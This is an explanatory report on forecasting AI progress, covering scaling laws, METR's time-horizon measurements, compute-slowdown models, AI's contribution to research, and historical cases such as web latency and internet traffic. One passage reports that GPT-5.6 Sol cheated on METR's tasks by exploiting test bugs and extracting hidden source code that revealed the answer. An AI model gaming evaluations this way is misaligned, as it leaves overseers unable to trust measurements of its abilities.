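In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied why long extrapolations fail by training hundreds of tiny models at each size. The loss scaled regularly even in models with four million parameters, but only when the researchers carefully tuned the training settings. They found no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings per size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. Some of the apparent unpredictability in earlier work may therefore come from poor tuning.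 Even with good tuning, forecasts from different samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged further from it, mainly because small models provide little information about *E*, the level below which the loss cannot fall.

The training method matters at least as much as the distance. For Pythia, the formula fitted by Schaeffer and colleagues implies that a model answering each GSM8K problem once would level off at roughly 14%, however much compute was used to train it. On the same test, predictions by Krajewski and colleagues were off by 5.6 points, or 9.7% of the score, which implies that their larger models scored nearly 60%. Those models used at most about twice the compute of the largest Pythia model, but a tenth of their training text was maths reasoning. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on general web text instead, scores on maths and programming fell to chance level.

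Better methods can also lower the compute needed to reach a given score. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, a model matched a 2020 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on a collection of tests with about a nineteenth of the training compute. A curve fitted to models like GPT-3 would have put that score much further in the future. So a developer can use these formulas to predict what more compute will achieve with today's method, but an outsider who uses them to predict when an ability will appear also has to guess how methods and data will change.

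### What happens after the text-prediction stage

Most of these formulas describe models that have only learned to predict text. Before releasing a model, developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, a stage called post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training makes little difference on tests of knowledge, where models fresh from text prediction are already close to the attainable boundary. Those models fall far below the boundary on maths and following instructions. A forecast based on the text-prediction stage would therefore be roughly right for knowledge but much too low for these skills.

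The formulas also have no term for tools. A model that can write and run a short program can multiply two long numbers correctly even if it predicts the digits poorly. Giving it a calculator doesn't change its training compute or its loss.

Developers can also use more compute each time someone runs a model, for instance by letting it try a problem several times. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one is right. With about a hundred attempts per problem, the ceiling in Schaeffer's formula for Pythia disappears. But a model can also score 10% by always solving the same tenth of the problems and never solving the rest, in which case more attempts don't help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that there is no general theory of when extra compute at this stage yields new information rather than repeated noise.

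Repeated attempts are worth paying for only if someone can also tell which answer is right. A programmer can check each attempt by running software tests. A person who asks for medical or legal advice usually has no such test, so ten different answers may help them no more than one.

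## Would AI progress slow if computing power grew more slowly?

Formulas for a language model's loss leave out post-training, tools and methods developers have yet to invent. The time horizon reflects all of these because it measures how a finished system does on whole tasks. Both the time horizon and the computing power behind AI have grown exponentially since 2019. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the two growth rates are proportional. If they are right, halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

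### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit, tests AI systems on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its estimated chance of success is 50%. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, first attempt most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts as the length of the task. The AI system then tries each task six times, and METR finds the 50% point by fitting an S-shaped curve that relates the system's chance of success to task length.

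The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the system works. A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

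At higher success rates, horizons are much shorter. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. If the curve uses a logarithmic scale for task length, it has a simple form:

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)ᵏ

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off. GPT-5's two figures imply a *k* of about 0.8, which gives it a 23% chance of completing a ten-hour task. The same curve puts its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

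METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so the 80% horizon reaches each length later. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon would take about 17 months to grow from GPT-5's level to the length of GPT-5's 50% horizon.

### How fast have horizons grown?

Most of the figures below come from the larger set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. The figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

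| System | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
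| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

The January figures are slightly too high for recent systems. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that lowered those systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. With the larger set of tasks, METR put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period (3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days since 2023 (6.9-fold) and 89 days since 2024 (17-fold).

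Some of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the original set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the systems had not changed.

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks take people that long or longer. To measure a system's horizon, METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks that it solves. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and relied on estimates for the rest.

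Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests and, in one task, extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. Its estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR scores those attempts, and METR doesn't consider any of these estimates reliable.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented newer tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The systems did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

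Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's figures for how long people take to do its tasks come from a small, biased sample, and that the tasks are unrealistic, partly because a computer must be able to mark them. METR accepts that most jobs are messier than its tasks. It also says its times are probably longer than an expert would need in a familiar job, because the people it tests start with little context.

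These problems would matter less for a growth forecast if they distorted every measurement by the same factor, because the doubling time would still be right. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between tests and real work is widening. Using company data, he estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous requests, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

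### How computing power could set the pace

The model proposed by Whitfill and colleagues begins with effective compute. This is training compute, *C*, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, *A*. If researchers find a method that reaches the same result with half the compute, *A* doubles. The time horizon then follows a power law:

horizon ∝ (*A* × *C*)^ε

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ε is about 0.454. With the same algorithms, ten times as much training compute would therefore make the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

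Next, they assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need computing power of their own, *E*:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β

Dividing by *A*^β makes each further percentage gain in *A* harder to find as *A* rises. For *A* to grow at a constant rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so β times the growth rate of *A* must equal λ times the growth rate of *E*. Algorithms therefore improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. For OpenAI, λ/β is about 0.95, by one estimate.

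Finally, suppose that a company always divides its computing power between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both then grow at the same rate, *g*, and:

growth rate of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

Since ε and λ/β are constants, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to *g*.

These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of computing power from 5× a year would leave it growing about 2.2× a year, the square root of five. A time horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every 14 months. Over five years, it would grow about 20-fold instead of 380-fold.

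Unlike in Kurzweil's model, each gain here is harder than the last, so research needs exponentially more computing to keep a steady pace. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would still find better algorithms, but more and more slowly.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The forecast works only if ε is the same for small and large amounts of compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the horizons of the Llama models on METR's tasks and estimated those of the Qwen models from benchmark scores. The models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so comparing them separates the effect of compute from that of algorithms better than a historical trend can.

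When the logarithm of horizon is plotted against the logarithm of training compute, with a different starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explains 90.6% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The largest models fall below the line, possibly because Meta trained its models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same text, which gave the larger models less text per parameter.

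To correct for this, they used Hoffmann's loss formula to calculate the minimum compute needed to reach each model's loss. With these adjusted figures, R² rose to 0.949.

That is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but a curve that flattens slightly fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. If the flattening is real, the researchers project that slower growth in computing power would delay AI's ability to do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

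Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two model families. It also leaves the second half of their argument untested. Comparing large and small models can show what training compute does, but not whether researchers would discover better algorithms more slowly if they could run fewer experiments. At a λ/β of 0.95, that effect accounts for almost half of the predicted growth in horizons.

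### A month of work in 2029 or 2033

To estimate dates with the model, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its spending on computing up to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025. They assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that total computing power would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's computing power would stay close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly.

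On the simple trend, AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2029. With the slowdown, they would do so in 2033. At 80% success, the slowdown delays one-month tasks by seven years. The delay is longer because AI systems will be further from that goal when the slowdown starts. For example, if the length of tasks they can complete doubles every 14 months instead of every seven, a goal four doublings away arrives 28 months late and one eight doublings away arrives 56 months late.

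The dates depend heavily on the budget forecast. If OpenAI spends more after 2028 than it planned in 2025, the delay will shrink. Limits on money or electricity could make the slowdown start earlier.

The starting point is also higher now. METR puts the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and a working month, about 167 hours, is only 3.4 doublings above that minimum. Even if every doubling from early 2026 took 14 months, the horizon would reach a working month in early 2030. The 2033 date therefore looks too late on METR's scale, unless the Mythos figure is badly wrong or growth in computing power slows much more than in OpenAI's forecast. This doesn't refute the proportional link between computing and horizons, because a projection can have the right growth rate but start too low.

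### Why did horizons grow faster?

A bigger problem is that the model's derivation assumes horizons grow at a constant rate. In METR's newer figures, they have grown 2.2 times as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, a developer whose computing power had been growing 5× a year would have had to raise that to about 35× a year to produce this acceleration. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show no increase close to that.

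Better algorithms are the obvious alternative explanation. Whitfill and colleagues calculate their contribution as a remainder:

growth rate of *A* = (growth rate of horizon / ε) − growth rate of *C*

Each year, developers need an estimated 3.5 times less compute to get the same result, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37 times. The estimate also depends heavily on the period. Assuming training compute grows 5× a year throughout, the same formula gives very different rates for METR's three doubling times.

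| Period | Horizon doubles every | Implied improvement in algorithms per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.4× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 14× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 110× |

The last figure is hard to believe as a lasting rate of discovery. The formula divides the horizon's growth by 0.454, which more than doubles any error in the measured trend. It also counts all gains that don't come from training compute as algorithmic progress, including those from better data, tools, and extra computing when someone runs the system.

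Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3× to 60× a year, partly because researchers measure different things. Estimates based on the loss on ordinary text leave out most of the benefit of post-training. Estimates based on how little computing power a new model needs to match an old one's test scores include that benefit, along with gains from training on a larger model's answers. Those last gains are only possible once someone has trained the larger model, so new models can match old ones with rapidly shrinking amounts of computing power even if the best systems aren't improving equally fast.

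The compute saved by a new method also depends on the scale at which it is used. Suppose that two methods perform equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 20% with the old method and 30% with the new one. To match the new method at 10²⁰ FLOP, the old method needs 16 times as much compute. To match it at 10²⁴ FLOP, the old method needs about 3,900 times as much.

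When the benefits of new methods depend on scale in this way, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from growing computing power. A developer whose compute stopped growing would get less out of each new method. Whitfill and colleagues' model doesn't include this effect, because it multiplies compute by the same factor *A* at every scale. It may therefore underestimate how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly.

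### GPT-5 and the shift to reasoning

GPT-5 shows that a developer can improve its models without a larger training run. Epoch AI says GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Yet when GPT-5 came out, it had the longest time horizon METR had measured. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be less capable than GPT-4.5.

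Much of the progress in AI in 2025 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models now used it to improve their reasoning. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of the year. They said such improvements had come largely without larger training runs.

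This is strong evidence against tying progress to the size of each training run, but weaker evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' model. Their model includes the computing power OpenAI uses for experiments as well as for final training runs, and they cite an estimate that the final runs use only about a tenth of the company's research computing. OpenAI could have used those experiments to find the methods that made GPT-5 better.

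Some of the gain may also be temporary. A developer who spends 1% of a training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold while adding only 9% to the total. After two such increases, reinforcement learning spending would equal the original budget, and further growth would again require much more computing power overall. Horizons could therefore grow fast for a few years and then return to a slower trend, even if researchers keep finding good ideas.

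### Can AI research make up for slower computing?

Whitfill and colleagues' main model treats computing power as the only limit on research. In an appendix, they add human researchers, who account for about two-thirds of the research input in an estimate for OpenAI. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6× a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, growth in horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

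The result barely changes because the number of staff grows much more slowly than computing power. AI systems that do research could change the result, since a company can copy them far faster than it can hire people. With the appendix's figures and compute growth of 5× a year, total research labour, human and automated, would have to grow about 8× a year to offset a halving of compute growth.

The table compares three assumptions about research, starting in each case from a seven-month doubling time.

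| What drives better algorithms | Doubling time if compute growth halves | If compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 14 months | Lengthens without limit |
| Compute, plus staff growing 1.6× a year | about 13 months | almost 5 years |
| Something unaffected by compute, at 3.5× a year | about 10 months | about 16 months |

Horizons grow more slowly in every row because training compute affects them directly as well as through research. The size of the slowdown depends mostly on whether researchers, or AI systems working for them, can find better methods without more experiments.

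The most detailed evidence on AI's contribution to research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Anthropic combines benchmark scores into a single index, and METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

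80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the overall speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times.

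Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes would have helped other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

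The public record alone is less clear. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that Anthropic's released models could show a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate of progress, though he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

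If METR is right, the rate of AI progress can change without a matching change in the growth of training compute, which is evidence against a strictly proportional relationship between the two. But Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if that growth slowed. METR's finding about training compute also leaves open how much the computing used for experiments and AI researchers contributed.

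Other measurements suggest that AI helps much more with some parts of research than with others. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from one of two randomly assigned AI models. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what those using its older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single, easily measured task. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but those figures came from informal polls and interviews.

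OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A research project needs all these steps, so people still have to do or correct the ones that agents handle badly.

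OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A team that would give up 30% of its computing power values the agents about as much as a 43% increase in the computing power it has left. Computing power that grows 5× a year increases by that much in under three months. The agents would have to keep becoming more valuable at a similar pace to replace that growth, and a single survey can't show whether they will.

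AI agents that automate research also use computing power. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up 62% in a month. If computing power grew more slowly, these agents would compete more with experiments and training runs for chips. Cheaper or more efficient agents would reduce this competition, but an agent that proposes a new training method still needs enough computing power to test it.

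## Have digital services improved as fast as hardware?

Hardware improved exponentially for decades before chatbots arrived, but digital services did not always improve as fast. Online video became practical roughly when hardware trends implied it would. But web pages have sped up far less than the machines and networks behind them, and many computers now take longer to display a typed letter than computers did in the 1980s.

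### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl explained why improving one part of a system has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a task's time goes on one part, and that this part becomes *s* times as fast. Then:

speed-up of the whole task = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If the part of a task that takes 80% of the time becomes 100 times as fast, it then takes 0.8% of the task's original time, while the rest still takes 20%. The whole task is then about 4.8 times as fast. Even if the improved part took no time, the whole task would be only five times as fast.

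The table applies the formula to the same task when the speed of the improving part doubles every two years.

| Years | Speed of the improving part | Speed of the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2× | 1.7× |
| 4 | 4× | 2.5× |
| 10 | 32× | 4.4× |
| 20 | 1,024× | 4.98× |

The task becomes 2.5 times as fast in the first four years, then takes another sixteen years to double in speed. A forecaster who watched only the first few years might conclude that the service was improving as fast as the hardware.

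A web page takes time to load because the browser exchanges messages with a distant server, the server prepares the page, the files travel over the network, and the browser runs scripts, the small programs that make the page interactive. In the invented example below, these steps happen one after another, and both the phone and its connection become ten times as fast.

| Source of delay | Before | After |
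|---|---|---|
| Ten round trips to the server, 50 milliseconds each | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Work on the server | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Transferring the files | 0.7 s | 0.07 s |
| Running scripts on the phone | 1.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Total | 2.5 s | 0.97 s |

The page loads 2.6 times as fast. Better servers could reduce the delay further, but physics sets a minimum time for each round trip. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a message from London to New York and back takes at least 55 milliseconds.

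Belshe (2010), in *More Bandwidth Doesn't Matter (Much)*, found that round-trip delay affected page load times more than bandwidth did, because a browser fetches a page through many short connections. Cloudflare's account of the test, which simulated page loads at different bandwidths and delays, gives load times of 3.1 seconds at 1 megabit per second (Mbps), 1.44 seconds at 5 Mbps and 1.36 seconds at 10 Mbps. Doubling the bandwidth from 5 to 10 Mbps cut the load time by only 6%. Belshe reckoned that cutting the transatlantic round trip from 150 to 100 milliseconds would speed up the internet more than raising a user's bandwidth from 3.9 Mbps to 1,000 Mbps.

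Those thresholds date from 2010, and today's larger pages can use more bandwidth. *Does More Bandwidth Really Not Matter (Much)?* (2025) also questions whether the finding still holds now that so much web traffic goes to phones over mobile networks.

### Does software cancel out the gains?

Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same, but programmers keep adding to it. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth observed that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. This became known as Wirth's law, which closely resembles Lanier's half-serious reverse Moore's law. Wirth blamed fast hardware, which makes bulky programs tolerable, and customers who can't tell essential features from merely pleasant ones.

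The median mobile home page grew from 845 kilobytes in July 2015 to about 2,560 kilobytes in July 2025, according to HTTP Archive's *Page Weight*. It tripled in ten years, doubling about every six years. The median desktop home page roughly doubled over the same period.

*Is The Web Getting Slower?* (Zeunert, 2020) showed that HTTP Archive data can't support a claim in the newsletter Frontend Focus that, over ten years, median page load times had not improved on desktop computers and had risen on phones. HTTP Archive had been testing mobile pages on a simulated 3G connection of 1.6 Mbps since 2013. Load times on that connection rose from 12.7 to 19.7 seconds, but few real users still had a connection that slow.

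Zeunert, writing for a company that sells website monitoring, estimated that a typical American phone would take 1.7 seconds to download a file as large as the median mobile page in 2013, and 0.9 seconds in 2020. The 2020 page would have taken 4.4 seconds on a 2013 connection, so better networks made this download almost five times as fast. But pages had also grown larger, so the median page downloaded only 1.9 times as fast in 2020 as in 2013. The model leaves out servers and scripts, so it gives only a rough idea of the real wait.

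More recent data on scripts also suggest that heavier code offsets some of the gains from faster hardware. HTTP Archive's *Performance* measures how long scripts stop a page from responding on a simulated, fixed-speed phone. The median rose from 1.2 seconds in 2024 to 1.9 seconds in 2025. Yet the share of mobile sites that responded quickly to real users' taps rose from 74% to 77%. HTTP Archive suggests that faster phones made up for the heavier code, although some of the extra work may also run when nobody is tapping.

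So Wirth's law is too pessimistic about the web, at least for people who can afford new phones and good connections. Someone who kept the same phone and connection would have seen the web slow down, because developers write pages for faster phones and connections.

The law fits typing much better. Luu, a programmer, tested computers made between 1977 and 2017, using a high-speed camera to measure the time from when a key starts to move until the letter has fully appeared on the screen. The research lab Ink & Switch lists some of his results, including 30 milliseconds for the Apple IIe, a 1983 home computer, and 100 milliseconds for a 2014 MacBook Pro. The Mac Observer gives 200 milliseconds for a 4.2 GHz Windows desktop from 2017, slightly longer than a message takes to travel around the world.

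Very little of this delay is calculation, so a faster processor would do little to reduce it. The Apple IIe checks its keyboard for input 556 times a second, while modern keyboards commonly do so 100 to 200 times. A modern operating system also passes each keystroke through several programs and often prepares a few screen images in advance, so a new letter appears only after those images have been shown. When Luu raised one computer's screen refresh rate from 24 to 165 times a second and changed nothing else, the delay fell by 90 milliseconds.

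Luu tested machines he happened to come across, and some of the old ones were slow. A Symbolics workstation from 1986 took 300 milliseconds to display a keystroke. He also didn't measure what users got in exchange for longer delays, such as running many programs at once. Still, processors became thousands of times faster while keystrokes mostly took longer to appear on screen, and nobody could have predicted that from a chart of processor speeds.

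### How much speed does software leave unused?

Programmers can also recover some of the lost speed. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers on a computer with 18 processor cores. They started with a simple program in Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run, then improved it step by step.

| Version | Running time | Speed compared with Python |
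|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 hours | 1× |
| C, a language closer to the machine | 9 minutes | 47× |
| C, using all the cores | 70 seconds | 366× |
| Also reordered to make better use of fast memory | 3.8 seconds | 6,727× |
| Also using the chip's special instructions for handling several numbers at once | 0.41 seconds | 62,806× |

The total gain on unchanged hardware equals 16 doublings, or 32 years of Moore's law at two years per doubling.

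Few programs can be sped up this much. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), which describes a similar comparison, warns that Python is completely unsuited to this problem and that the results will be "very exaggerated". In practice, people who multiply large tables in Python use routines that experts have already tuned. Amdahl's law also limits the gain, since a program that spends half its time on other work can't become even twice as fast this way.

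Such unused speed makes hardware trends less useful for forecasting how fast a service will be. A company can make a slow service much faster in a few months by rewriting it, or never rewrite it and waste ten years of better chips. The choice depends on what programmers' time costs and whether customers complain.

### The internet that doubled every 100 days

Forecasters can also go wrong by extrapolating demand for a service from a growth rate nobody has checked. In the late 1990s, executives, officials and investors repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, or every 100 days. Doubling every 100 days means growing more than 12-fold a year, and doubling every three months means growing 16-fold.

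In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko estimated that traffic on the main American networks had only about doubled each year since early 1997, after growing faster in 1995 and 1996. He and his colleague Coffman had already put growth at about 100% a year in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), so the better estimate was public well before the telecoms crash.

Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic was not growing sixteenfold a year. At the end of 1994, the main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month. Six years of sixteenfold growth would have multiplied that by 17 million. Odlyzko calculated that even with 500 million users, each would have been receiving 1,500 kilobits per second day and night. Most people had modems that ran at 28 kilobits per second at best, and they used them for less than an hour a day. Traffic at the end of 2000 was probably 20,000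 to 35,000 terabytes a month, around 2,000 times its 1994 level.

Part of the confusion came from treating one company's traffic as the whole internet's. In a message quoted by Min (2010), Jessica Yu, who had worked for the network operator UUNet, recalled hearing its executive Mike O'Dell give talks about traffic doubling every 100 days, and pointed out that UUNet carried only part of the internet's traffic.

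In this case people expected too much growth, which is the opposite of the error Kurzweil warns about. Exponential growth bias may even have helped the claim survive, because someone who underestimates how much 16-fold growth compounds over six years won't notice that the result is impossible.

The claim also affected investment. Odlyzko reports that James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, cited it to analysts in 2000 as proof that the supply of optical fibre could not keep up with demand. Coffman and Odlyzko write in *Growth of the Internet* that the telecoms crash came when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded traffic. The false growth rate was probably one of several causes of the overbuilding, along with cheap capital and general enthusiasm for internet companies.

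Traffic did not quickly fill new capacity either. Odlyzko had detailed records for the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States. Traffic on that link grew steadily at 88% a year for almost five years, while capacity grew at 165% a year. When the operator tripled the capacity at the end of 1998, traffic growth rose briefly and then returned to its usual rate. Faster links still benefited users by reducing congestion, but a traffic forecast based on capacity growth would have been much too high.

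### Why video streaming was easier to forecast

Online video is a better example of a service that hardware trends could have forecast. In 2000, 1.5 Mbps was enough for well-compressed video of reasonable quality, about 54 times what the best home modems of the mid-1990s could carry (28 kilobits per second). Conffab's *How web bloat impacts users with slow devices* (2024) cites an estimate by the web designer Jakob Nielsen that the bandwidth of high-end connections grows by 50% a year. At that rate, a 54-fold increase takes just under ten years, so home users with the best connections would have been able to stream video in about 2005, and others a few years later.

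YouTube launched in 2005. Netflix, which began by mailing DVDs, started streaming films in January 2007. Its chief executive, Reed Hastings, had said in 2005 that the company was named after the internet because it expected to deliver films that way.

Storage also had to become cheap. At 1.5 Mbps, a two-hour film takes up 1.35 gigabytes. That much disk space cost several hundred dollars in the mid-1990s and about a dollar ten years later. Time Warner began a video-on-demand trial in Florida in 1994 but closed it in 1997, when the equipment was still far too expensive for a mass market.

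This forecast had advantages that most service forecasts lack. A film of a given quality needs a fixed number of bits per second, so the requirement was known in advance. The service was limited mainly by bandwidth and storage, which were both improving steadily. A film is also one large file, so round-trip delays hardly matter once it starts to play. In terms of Amdahl's law, nearly the whole task depended on the parts that were improving.

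Even so, the trend could only predict when streaming would become affordable, not whether film studios would license their work or whether people would rather download films and keep them. At least one careful analysis of internet traffic around 2000 concluded that streaming would remain a small part of the total because people would prefer to download. The 50% growth rate also describes the best connections, so it is a poor guide to when a typical household would have a fast enough one.

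Most new services also spread slowly. Odlyzko noted that, apart from the web itself, new internet products still took about ten years to reach a large share of the public, much like new products elsewhere.

### How much of the saving reached buyers?

Cloud computing is a direct test of whether cheaper hardware means cheaper services, because the service is computing itself. Customers rent processing, databases or storage in a provider's data centres instead of buying machines. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, collected the prices of Amazon Web Services, the largest provider, from 2009 to 2016. For processing and databases, they used regressions to adjust the prices for memory, processor power and other features, so that a better machine at the same price counts as a price cut.

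| Service | Average fall per year, whole period | Before 2014 | 2014 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | 7% | 5% | 10.5% |
| Databases (from 2010) | 12% | 3% | 23% |
| Storage | 17% | 12% | 25% |

The price index for processing fell from 100 to 48.7 in nearly eight years, which implies an average fall closer to 9% a year than the reported 7%. If the price had halved every two years, it would have fallen by 93% instead of about half.

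The price cuts also came in steps, and in most quarters prices did not change. In the first quarter of 2014, the adjusted price of processing fell by 28%, just as Microsoft began to post its own prices online. Byrne and colleagues suspect that Amazon was responding to the competition. No one could have predicted the timing of that cut from a smooth hardware trend, although years of cheaper hardware presumably made it affordable.

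The price of rented processing also has to cover buildings, electricity, staff and the provider's profit. Fortune (2016) reported that networking and data analysis prices had not fallen like computing and storage prices, and that moving data out of a cloud was very expensive. A company that used all these services would have saved less than the table suggests.

The table understates the savings in other ways. It uses list prices for customers who make no commitment, and many customers move to cheaper long-term contracts as they gain experience. Renting by the hour also lets customers avoid buying machines that would sit idle, and an index of hourly prices doesn't include that saving. Prices fell by 7% to 17% a year, faster than for most services but more slowly than for hardware.

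### Solow's productivity paradox

If better hardware improves services across the economy, it should eventually raise productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

American output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s. Growth rose to 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, and many economists thought the productivity paradox was over. It then fell to 1.3% from 2005 to 2015. Computing per dollar grew exponentially in all three periods, so no one could have used that trend to predict when productivity growth would speed up or slow down.

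Mismeasurement is one possible explanation, since statisticians may miss improvements in quality, and free services such as search engines add little to measured output. Byrne and colleagues found that cloud companies build many of their own servers from parts, and that official figures probably leave out most of this investment. Including it would raise growth in computing equipment investment by about two percentage points a year from 2007 to 2015, but it would raise growth of the whole economy, before adjusting for inflation, by only 0.03 points a year.

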